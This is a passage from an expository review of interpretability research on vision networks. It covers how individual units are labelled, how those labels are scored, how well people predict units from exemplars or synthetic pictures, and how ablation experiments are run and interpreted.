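4. Mark as active every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, over the whole dataset, and divide by the number that are either. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
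6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's active region covers 100 pixels, the dogs cover 300, and the two regions share 50. Together they cover 100 + 300 − 50 = 350 pixels, so the IoU is 50/350, or about 0.14. That is more than three times the cutoff of 0.04, so the unit counts as a dog detector. Yet it misses 250 of the 300 dog pixels, and half of its active region lies on something else. Even 16 shared pixels would have been enough, since 16/384 is just over 0.04.

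The threshold in step 2 helps explain why the cutoff is so low, because it allows a unit to be active at only 0.5 per cent of positions. If sky fills 10 per cent of the dataset, a unit active only in the sky can score at most about 0.5/10 = 0.05. If sky fills 20 per cent, the limit is 0.025, which is below the cutoff, so no unit can get the label.

Bau and colleagues used the cutoff mainly to compare networks by counting the distinct concepts that each network's units match. They report that changing the cutoff changes the counts but not the order of the networks. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't make any single label more accurate. Random combinations of the same units matched far fewer concepts, so the labels are not arbitrary. But a unit can pass the cutoff for several concepts, and the program keeps only the best match, so a polysemantic unit gets a single label.

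Bau and colleagues checked the labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They showed paid online workers 15 highlighted image patches per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the fifth convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. These percentages cover only the units for which workers had already accepted a human description, 194 of the 256 in the fifth layer. The workers saw only the patches that activated each unit most strongly, so the check did not test whether the labels fit weaker activations.

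Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot find a concept that Broden lacks, so a unit that responds to one gets either no label or the label of a similar concept. For example, the program labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

### Class selectivity and stricter measures

A simpler measure needs only the class of each whole picture. The class selectivity index compares a unit's mean activation on its preferred class, μ_A, with its mean activation on all other pictures, μ_rest:

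selectivity = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest).

With means of 0.9 and 0.1, the index is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If activations are never negative, the index is 0 when the means are equal and 1 when the unit responds only to the class.

However, the index compares only averages, so it can be high for a unit that also responds strongly to many other images. Suppose 1,000 butterfly photographs each give an activation of 0.9. Of 720,000 other photographs, one in twenty gives 2 and the rest give 0, so their mean is 0.1. The index is still 0.8, but 36,000 of the other photographs activate the unit more strongly than any butterfly does.

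Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that several measures of selectivity gave very different results for the same units in AlexNet. They recorded the responses of about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they sampled had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 of them had a single class that made up more than 90 per cent of the 60 photographs that activated the unit most strongly.

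One unit had an index of 0.92, and monarch butterflies made up 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly. A 2015 study counted a unit as an object detector if this share was above three quarters, and by that standard this one detected monarchs. But the full set contained 1,241 monarchs, and the other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly than those 60 photographs did, including 72 that did not activate it at all.

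Lowering the threshold captures more photographs of monarchs but also more photographs of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of monarch photographs above the threshold plus the share of other photographs below it, minus 1. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. This unit scored 0.82, but more than 99 per cent of the photographs above its best threshold did not show monarchs.

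These two figures are compatible because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. A detector that caught 90 per cent of monarchs and wrongly let through 8 per cent of the other photographs would also score 0.82, yet about 98 per cent of what it let through would be something else. The false-alarm figure is therefore a harsh standard for one class in a thousand. They also measured the share of a class's pictures that activate a unit more strongly than every picture outside the class, which is less sensitive to how rare the class is. The highest share for any unit they tested was 8 per cent. Allowing 5 per cent of false alarms produced a similar pattern.

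None of the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in newer networks met the three-quarters standard. For one unit, the photographs that activated it most strongly included no buses.

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they concede that this depends on what the term means. They think the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in images of monarchs than in other images. That seems right, and it means that a poor score against class labels does not rule out a describable function. A unit that responded perfectly to wheels, for example, would do badly as a detector of cars.

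In the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) compared selectivity measures over many more models and found that the values of the common measures cluster at the top or bottom of their range. Martin also found that the class for which a unit is most selective is rarely the class for which it matters most.

### From a fixed vocabulary to free text

Later methods allow a wider range of labels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. Compositional Explanations (2020) searches for logical combinations of Broden concepts, such as "cat OR dog", which suits polysemantic units. An extension of it divides a unit's activations into five ranges and finds a combination for each. INVERT (2023) builds its combinations from the class labels of whole pictures, so it needs no outlines.

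Captioning methods don't use a fixed list of labels. MILAN (2022) trains a small network to describe the pictures that activate a unit most, and Describe-and-Dissect (2025) uses ready-made language models for the same purpose. CLIP-Dissect (2023) does use a list, which can include thousands of common English words. It uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to find the entry that best fits the pictures that activate a unit most.

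Linear Explanations (2024) describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This sum predicts an activation of 3 for an image of a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both. Unlike the captioning methods, Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations, not just the highest ones.

MAIA (2024) is a language model agent that can run its own tests. It can look at exemplars, generate new pictures or edit existing ones before it writes a description. It could, for instance, remove the collar from a photograph of a dog and see whether the activation falls. This costs more than the other methods. Oikarinen and colleagues spent about $65 on labelling 100 units of one network and $116 on 100 units of another, and the first run produced no description for 10 to 20 of each hundred. *LINE* (2026) also uses a language model, which works towards a label over several rounds and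 generates images of candidate concepts.

### Generating pictures of the label

If a label can be any phrase, no dataset will have enough examples of every possible label. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates the examples. A text-to-image model makes a set of pictures from the label, and the method compares the unit's activations on these with its activations on ordinary photographs.

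It calculates two scores. The AUC is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a random photograph, so 0.5 is chance. If four photographs give activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and two generated pictures give 2.5 and 4, the generated picture has the higher activation in 7 of the 8 pairs, and the AUC is 0.875. The mean activation difference is the average for the generated pictures minus the average for the photographs, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs. Here it is (3.25 − 1.5) / 1.29, or about 1.4.

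Kopf and colleagues first tried this on output units, whose correct labels they knew. Across 50 units in each of four networks, correct class names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. They then scored automatic labels for 50 units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50. INVERT averaged 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44, which is no better than chance. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. In ResNet18, labels for earlier layers scored lower than labels for later ones, whichever method produced them.

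MILAN's labels for units include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues point out that a text-to-image model can hardly draw these, so a low score may reflect either a bad label or a bad picture. They argue that people should be able to understand an explanation anyway. That is a reasonable objection to "nothing", but less so to "white areas", which clearly describes what a unit in an early layer might respond to.

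A label can also score high when it is too narrow. If a unit responds to all cats, the label "black cat" will score very well, because pictures of black cats will activate the unit as strongly as pictures of any other cats.

### Measures that miss a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues studied this kind of error in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, the comparison of scoring methods that includes the unit for pets and its six test pictures. Three ways of scoring a label for that unit give different answers:

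| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only the strongest pictures are measuring the first share, which cannot separate "pet" from "animal". Generated pictures measure something close to the second, which cannot separate "pet" from "dog". (The names are a trap for anyone who reads the papers side by side. Gale and colleagues call the first share precision, while Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall, because they use the label to predict the activation and not the other way round.)

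They turned the example into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 measures. The first randomly removes the label from about half of the pictures that have it. The second adds the label to random pictures until about twice as many have it. Both changes make a correct label fit worse, so its score should drop. A measure passed a check if the score dropped for more than 90 per cent of units. Only five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. One that failed was the share of pictures activating the unit that have the label, which did not drop for any unit when the label was added to extra pictures.

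Both CoSy scores failed the test with missing labels, dropping for only 53 and 60 per cent of units. One of them, the mean activation difference, changes little when the concept is rare. Removing half the labels at random leaves the average activation of the remaining labelled pictures about the same, and the pictures that lose the label are too few among thousands of others to change the unlabelled average much.

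Most mistaken labels are too broad or too narrow. A label is too narrow if it names only one of the patterns a polysemantic unit responds to, while "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to birds in flight. Network Dissection's IoU can detect both errors, so the method's weakness is its low cutoff and limited vocabulary rather than its measure. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a label should be tested on different pictures from those used to choose it. They also tested the measures on units with known functions, and correlation was the best at scoring correct labels above incorrect ones.

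### Ratings over the whole range of activations

To calculate a correlation, someone has to say whether the label fits each picture, including the thousands that hardly activate the unit. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, with three raters each, this would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample doesn't help much, because if 50 of the photographs show the concept, 180 random ones will probably include none.

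When choosing photographs to rate, the crowd-sourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues favours those where the activation is high and where SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, detects the concept. A photograph that is ten times as likely to be picked as in a uniform sample counts for a tenth as much, which removes the bias. They estimate that this method reduces the number of ratings needed about thirtyfold.

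Raters also make mistakes, and in a trial they were wrong 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appeared in 50 of 50,000 photographs, raters with that error rate would correctly identify about 44 of them and wrongly report the concept in about 6,500 others. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the raters' answers with a starting probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 1 per cent, yes answers from two raters raise it to only about 31 per cent. The starting probability can be the same for every photograph or come from SigLIP.

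In the version of *Beyond Top Activations* presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 180 photographs per label, at a cost of about $2. They compared five methods on 100 random units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The table gives the average correlation between label and activation.

| Method | ResNet-50, majority vote | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, majority vote | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
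|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| INVERT (one concept) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Linear Explanations came first throughout, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant when Bayes' rule used the same starting probability for every photograph. This version gets its concept scores from SigLIP, so its larger lead in the SigLIP columns may come partly from using the same model to choose and judge the labels.

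All of these correlations are low. Their squares give the share of variation they account for, which is about 6 per cent for the best figure in the table and below 2 per cent for every majority vote. This is partly because raters make errors, and a label that either fits or doesn't cannot follow gradual changes in activation. Longer explanations do better. In an automated version of the test, with SigLIP in place of the raters, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 on ResNet-50 with one concept and 0.38 with between four and five. Network Dissection scored 0.12 on the same test, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that late ImageNet units tend to distinguish.

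The researchers did not expect the methods based on large language models to do so poorly. They suggest that these methods produce overly specific labels because they use only the images that activate a unit most strongly, and that their quality varies more from unit to unit. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect might do better on directions from a learned dictionary, which have fewer unrelated meanings.

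### Discarding labels that fail

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIEVE, a program that tests labels as part of the labelling process. SIEVE first drops units with no clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times their median. It takes the 20 pictures that most strongly activate each remaining unit, crops them to the active region, sorts them into clusters and uses CLIP to propose two concepts per cluster. It then generates pictures of each concept and measures the activation rate, which is the share of those pictures that push the unit into the top 1 per cent of its usual activations. For one unit of ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98 per cent and was kept, while "small round beards" had a rate of 26 per cent.

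On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. These figures are not directly comparable, because SIEVE calculates the average, discards every label below it and then averages the rest. For example, four labels with rates of 20, 50, 80 and 90 per cent average 60 per cent. Discarding the lower two raises the average to 85 per cent, though no label has improved. Without this verification step, SIEVE's average was 73 per cent, which is fairer to compare with 58 per cent but still excludes the units SIEVE dropped at the start.

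Discarding labels that hardly activate their unit is still useful, because no label is better for a user than "small round beards". But the activation rate is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit, so it also cannot detect labels that are too narrow. "Curly dense coat" would also score 98 per cent on a unit that responded to any kind of fur. The check also depends on which images the generator can produce. SIEVE's activation rate was 84 per cent on a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes, but 75 per cent on one trained on satellite images, which look unlike the generated pictures.

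## Whether people can predict a unit from its pictures

A label reduces a set of pictures to a few words and may lose much of what the pictures contain. This loss could explain the low correlations that Oikarinen and colleagues measured for labels. To test the pictures themselves, researchers show them to people and ask what the unit will do on a new photograph. People predict this well when the new photographs are extreme cases, but much less well otherwise.

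### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) show participants nine pictures that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Between the two sets are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit more. A participant who guessed would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

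The two photographs differ greatly in how strongly they activate the unit. The researchers ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by the average of the unit's activation map, then took the strong one from ranks 91 to 110 and the weak one from the bottom 20. They measured activations before the ReLU, so the weak photographs are those that suppress the unit most, rather than any of the many that leave it inactive. They made the task this easy to find an upper limit on how much the pictures can help.

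In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels from nine layers of Inception-V1. Each worked with exemplars, with synthetic pictures made by the 2017 method, and with no pictures. A second experiment covered 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople.

| Pictures shown | Participants | Correct with exemplars | Correct with synthetic pictures |
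|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong, nine weak (first experiment) | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong, nine weak (second experiment) | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strong (second experiment) | 23 | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong, nine weak (online repeat) | 260 | 84% | 65% |

Accuracy was close to 50 per cent with no pictures, so both kinds of picture carry information about the unit. Borowski and colleagues had included the exemplars only as a baseline, but the synthetic pictures did not beat it. With exemplars, people were also about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right, and more confident. Laypeople did as well as experts.

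*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports the online repeat. The researchers used only nine of the channels and showed each participant one kind of picture. The replication was not independent, because the two teams overlap heavily. It was well planned, though, with enough participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference half as large as the original.

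Accuracy varied a lot between channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic pictures and nine did with exemplars, while for another these scores were reversed. With only ten answers per channel, some of this variation is luck. The easy channels seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the hard ones had reference pictures that varied or shared a feature people have no name for. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

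The synthetic pictures also produced activations about ten times as high as the strongest photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early, once activations reached the level of the photographs, the pictures had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. So the synthetic pictures that people can interpret produce activations well above those of the photographs they are supposed to explain.

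One possible objection is that exemplars have an unfair advantage, because they and the two pictures in the question are all photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on photographs. That answers the charge of unfairness well, but participants may still have been simply matching photographs that look alike.

### Covering part of a photograph

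Synthetic pictures made by activation maximisation are supposed to show only what raises a unit's activation. Exemplars may not reveal whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two nearly always appear together. If synthetic pictures do separate the two, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how the unit responds when part of a photograph is hidden.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in the same 2021 paper. They took a photograph that activates a unit very strongly and made two copies, each with a square of flat colour covering a different part. They placed the square to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants looked at nine reference pictures and had to pick the copy that activates the unit more. This required working out what the reference pictures had in common and seeing which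 copy still showed it.

The experiment tested 250 online workers who had passed attention checks on 18 channels of Inception-V1, with 50 workers in each of five conditions. Without reference pictures, people were right 60 per cent of the time. With synthetic pictures, accuracy was 68 per cent in the paper's abstract and 67 per cent in its results. The other three conditions used exemplars, a mixture of five exemplars and four synthetic pictures, or exemplars blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most to the unit, and accuracy was 66 or 67 per cent in each. Only the condition without pictures differed significantly from the rest.

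*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, the synthetic pictures had a utility of about 8 percentage points in the occlusion task, while exemplars had a utility of about 40 points in the first two-choice experiment.

People reached 60 per cent without any pictures because general knowledge about photographs helps. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object would have scored 63 per cent, as would always choosing the copy in which it hides the plainer region. Of the simple rules the researchers tried, one based on a computer model of where people look in a picture most closely matched the participants' choices. Some of the 68 per cent must therefore come from a sense of what is prominent in a photograph,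 which is unrelated to the particular unit.

The two lead authors, who had designed the task, completed all the trials themselves and did only 1 to 6 per cent better than the online workers, so carelessness does not explain the small benefit. The square was 90 pixels wide on a picture 224 pixels wide, so it covered 16 per cent of the area and could easily hide both a dog's eyes and much of its face. The test is therefore poorly suited to checking whether synthetic pictures help people distinguish a unit that responds to eyes from one that responds to faces. In some photographs the two squares also produced nearly the same activation, and people tended to do better where the difference was larger.

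Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task to test MACO, their method for making more natural synthetic pictures. The 174 participants judged units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Each participant saw pictures from the 2017 method, pictures from MACO, MACO pictures in which the less important areas were transparent, or no pictures. People chose correctly significantly more often with either version of MACO than with the 2017 method. Their accuracy with the 2017 method did not differ significantly from their accuracy with no pictures. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

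This is the best evidence that better synthetic pictures help people, but no participant saw exemplars, so it doesn't show whether MACO's pictures help as much as exemplars do. The units also all came from the output layer, where each one scores a class. A participant who recognises a shark in the pictures can therefore answer correctly by keeping the shark uncovered, without learning anything about the network's inner units.

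### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

All the two-choice results above come from one mid-2010s network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on nine networks, with 767 units and more than 1,900 online participants. The networks ranged in size from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and most of the others on only about a million labelled photographs.

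There were two reasons to expect larger networks and datasets to make units easier to predict from their pictures. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, which might mean that they use features people recognise. And if superposition occurs because a layer has too few units for its patterns, larger networks should have less of it.

Neither produced an improvement. With exemplars, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on Inception-V1. Exemplars again beat synthetic pictures for every network on which the researchers compared the two. The researchers did not test synthetic pictures of the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them. Synthetic pictures worked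 noticeably better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny malicious changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less well than exemplars.

In most of the networks, a layer's position made little difference to how well people predicted its units. In the two trained on captions, however, people predicted units in later layers much better than those in earlier ones.

More importantly, people predicted units less accurately when the photographs in the question were less extreme. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the networks, replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations and keeping the reference pictures the same. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others. Yet accuracy with exemplars fell sharply at this first step, and accuracy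 with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance. The units people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted well in the harder versions.

This test would be unfair if a unit responded in one way at the top of its range and in another way below, because reference pictures from the top could not be expected to help people predict the rest. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate bump at the top. They infer that the photographs at the 99th percentile reflect the same kind of behaviour as the strongest ones.

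That inference is weaker than it looks. A unit might respond most to dogs' faces and less to teddy bears and carpets. Its activations for the three could merge into one smooth tail, even though nearly all the top pictures would be of dogs. This would account for the fall in accuracy, but it would not make the pictures a better explanation of the unit.

### Replacing the participants

Testing every unit of Inception-V1 with people would cost about $25,000, so the 2023 comparison could sample only a few dozen units from each network. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, NeurIPS 2024) replaced the participants with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look and was trained partly on people's judgements of similarity.

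Call the strongly activating reference pictures E⁺ and the weakly activating ones E⁻, and the two photographs in the question q⁺ and q⁻. The program compares each photograph with every reference picture and averages the similarities to get s(q, E). It then calculates

d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and turns d into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kd)).

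The constant k sets how quickly the probability rises with d. The researchers fitted it to the human results for 5 per cent of the units. Suppose the strong photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the weak photograph has averages of 0.35 and 0.45. Then d = 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and with k = 5 the probability is 0.88. If each photograph were equally similar to both sets, d would be 0 and the probability would be 0.5, the same as guessing. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 such questions.

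Across the units from the 2023 comparison, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. The researchers estimate that even a perfect score would reach only about 0.82, because accuracy measured from just 30 human answers per unit is noisy. When the score and accuracy were averaged over each network, the correlation was 0.98.

They also made a prediction in advance, which is a stronger test. The program picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, Inception-V1 and ResNet-50, from units that nobody had yet judged. Its average scores were 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups and 0.99 for the high groups. Another 236 participants then did the task. They were most accurate on the high-scoring units, less accurate on randomly chosen units, and least accurate on the low-scoring units.

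The program made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and Inception-V1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower averages, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The 2023 study found no such relation for exemplars, but it covered only nine networks, too few to reliably detect a correlation of that size.

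Networks differ mostly in their worst units. The best units score about 0.95 in almost every network, but the networks with the widest spread also have a second cluster of units that score only slightly above 0.5. A lower average therefore often means that a network has more units whose exemplars barely help people predict them, rather than that all its units are slightly harder to predict.

Within networks, scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. Units in wider layers scored higher, which fits the superposition hypothesis. For convolutional and fully connected layers, the correlation with width was 0.94, but the researchers calculated it from the averages of five large groups of layers, which removes nearly all the variation between individual layers. They also note that width tends to vary with other properties, such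 as depth. Still, they take the correlation as a hint that widening layers would improve interpretability more than adding layers.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic scores for how clearly a unit's example pictures share a theme and for whether they contain several distinct themes. Its user studies checked the scores against people's perception of the pictures. The scores are useful for finding polysemantic units, but they don't measure whether people who see a clear theme in the examples can predict the unit's response to a new photograph.

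### What a correct answer shows

The program that replaced the participants measures only how alike pictures look overall, without any hypothesis about what the unit responds to, yet its choices agree with people's almost as closely as the noise in their answers allows. This shows that the two-choice task requires hardly anything more than comparing pictures, though it doesn't prove that people do the task that way. Geirhos and colleagues imagined a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A participant who wrongly thinks the unit detects cows will still be right every time when choosing between a photograph of a cow in a field and one of a kitchen.

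Participants can also succeed by elimination. Several told Borowski and colleagues that they looked for the photograph resembling the weak reference pictures and chose the other one. The weak photographs are those that suppress the unit most, so they often have a recognisable theme. A participant could therefore score well by learning what suppresses the unit, with little idea of what activates it. This is real knowledge about the unit, but people who say they know what a unit detects usually mean that they know what activates it.

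The choice of extreme photographs matters more than either of these points. An accuracy of 92 per cent means that people can tell the top of a unit's range from the bottom. For the unit for dogs' faces, nine pictures of dogs would let people easily choose a dog over a blank wall, but would not help them choose between a carpet and a bookshelf. Geirhos and colleagues proved that the extremes alone cannot guarantee good predictions of the responses between them, and the fall in accuracy at the 99th percentile suggests that this is also a practical problem in trained networks. Borowski and colleagues had warned in 2020 that their result might not hold for less extreme photographs.

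None of these tasks tests whether people can predict how a unit affects the classification. The occlusion task comes closest because it involves an intervention, but the intervention is on the photograph, and participants predict the unit's activation. To check their stimuli, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely classes before and after covering part of each photograph with a square. The two lists shared at least one class for 97.8 per cent of the photographs. This is a lenient criterion, but it suggests that the squares usually changed the network's output rather little, even though the researchers had placed half of them to reduce a unit's activation as much as possible.

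Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated the automated score for an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights. The average was above chance, apparently because many of the units responded to colour. People could have predicted such units to some extent by noticing that the strong pictures were all blue, for example. But an untrained network cannot classify anything, so whatever the pictures reveal about its units can't explain how a network recognises objects.

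### The dispute over synthetic pictures

Critics of feature visualisation say researchers adopted it because the pictures looked convincing, without testing whether it helped anybody do anything. The record largely supports them. The method dates from 2009, but in 2020 Borowski and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether it helped people understand activations inside a network. The critics also point out that researchers often checked their reading of a synthetic picture against exemplars for the same unit. If the exemplars settle whether the reading is right, it isn't obvious what the synthetic picture is for. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and lists feature visualisation first among the interpretability findings of which it says "none have stood the test of time".

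Another complaint, that the published pictures are hand-picked, matters less. In their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues compared nine channels chosen for their readable pictures with 36 random ones. People did slightly better on the chosen channels, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the results for both kinds of picture.

Defenders reply that synthetic pictures were meant to be used alongside exemplars, not in place of them. In their view, exemplars show what a unit responds to in practice, and the synthetic picture narrows down which part of them matters. The paper that introduced the 2017 method shows units whose exemplars look much alike and whose synthetic pictures appear to single out one aspect of them. If so, comparing synthetic pictures alone with exemplars alone doesn't test the synthetic pictures as they were meant to be used.

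The occlusion experiment did test the combination, and five exemplars with four synthetic pictures helped no more than nine exemplars did. This is evidence against the defenders' view, since the task requires narrowing down the important part of a photograph. The evidence is not very strong, because of the size of the square and because the experiment covered only 18 channels of a single network.

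The critics are right that the claims went beyond what had been tested, but "none have stood the test of time" is too sweeping, since synthetic pictures raised accuracy from near chance to 82 per cent in the first experiment. However, exemplars did better, take almost no effort to collect and need no regulariser. Synthetic pictures are worth the extra work only if people can learn something from them that they can't learn from exemplars. A fair test of that would use a newer method such as MACO, show its pictures next to exemplars, and cover areas small enough to separate an eye from a face.

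## Whether changing a unit changes the classification

A person who can predict a unit's activation on every photograph may still not know whether the classifier uses it. To find out, researchers change the activation and see what happens to the output. Removing one unit usually has little effect on a classifier's overall accuracy, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes. Even if removing a unit changes nothing, the classifier may still be using it.

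### How an ablation works

An ablation experiment has five steps:

1. Run labelled test pictures through the intact network, and record the logits and the predicted class for each one.
2. Choose a unit. In a convolutional layer this is a whole channel, so the change will affect every position in its activation map.
3. Replace the unit's activation with a fixed value, usually zero, on every picture.
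4. Run the later layers again on the altered activations, without retraining.
5. Compare the new outputs with the old ones.

Researchers can compare overall accuracy, accuracy on each class, or the logits before and after removing a unit, and the choice affects what they find. Suppose a test set has 100 classes with 50 pictures each, and removing a unit makes the network misclassify 20 more pictures of one class. Accuracy on that class falls by 40 percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by 0.4. Neither accuracy measure reflects changes that leave the predicted class the same. If the correct class's logit is 4 higher than the next highest and removing the unit reduces that gap to 1, accuracy doesn't change, even though the unit accounted for three quarters of the gap.

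The network is deliberately not retrained. Engineers who remove units to make a network smaller often retrain it afterwards, and it can then recover its accuracy. This recovery shows that the network can learn to manage without those units, but it is little evidence of whether the original network used them.

### The replacement value and amplification

In the two-channel classifier from the beginning, setting the ear channel to zero lowered the probability of "cat" from 0.92 to 0.12. Suppose that the channel's mean over the whole dataset is 1. Replacing its activation of 3 with this mean gives logits of 1 and 1.5, and a "cat" probability of 0.38. The measured drop is then 0.54 instead of 0.80 for the same channel and photograph.

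Most researchers set a unit to zero rather than to its mean, but neither value always does less damage. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports that the mean did significantly more damage than zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One possible reason is that many units are inactive on most pictures. If a unit has an activation of 10 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest, setting it to zero changes its activation on only a tenth of the pictures. Setting it to its mean of 1 changes its activation on all of them, to a value it never normally has. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reports a few cases in which the mean did slightly less damage than zero in fully connected networks.

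Amplifying a unit multiplies its activation, and can give a different result from removing the unit. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives the ear channel an activation of 1 and the collar channel 3. The cat logit is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and the dog logit is 0.5 × 1 + 3 = 3.5, so the classifier answers "dog". Removing the ear channel changes the logits to −3 and 3, and the answer stays "dog". Multiplying the ear channel by five changes them to 7 and 5.5, and the answer becomes "cat". Amplification therefore shows that a high activation in this channel can produce the answer "cat", but not that the channel contributed much to the original answer. Multiplying also has no effect on a unit whose activation is zero, and a large factor can produce activations far above those that any photograph produces.

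### Removing units one after another

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks do well on new pictures while others only memorise the pictures they were trained on. To produce memorising networks, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a photograph of a frog might have the label "truck". A network can learn such labels only by memorising them. They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy on the training pictures fell.

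They did this with a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In all three, accuracy fell sooner in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on correct ones. They attribute this to memorising taking up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, which makes a randomly chosen unit more likely to matter.

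The same pattern appeared among 200 networks of the same design trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, with only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate varied. The five networks that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. This makes it harder to explain a good classifier unit by unit, because removing a single unit reveals less than it does in a worse one.

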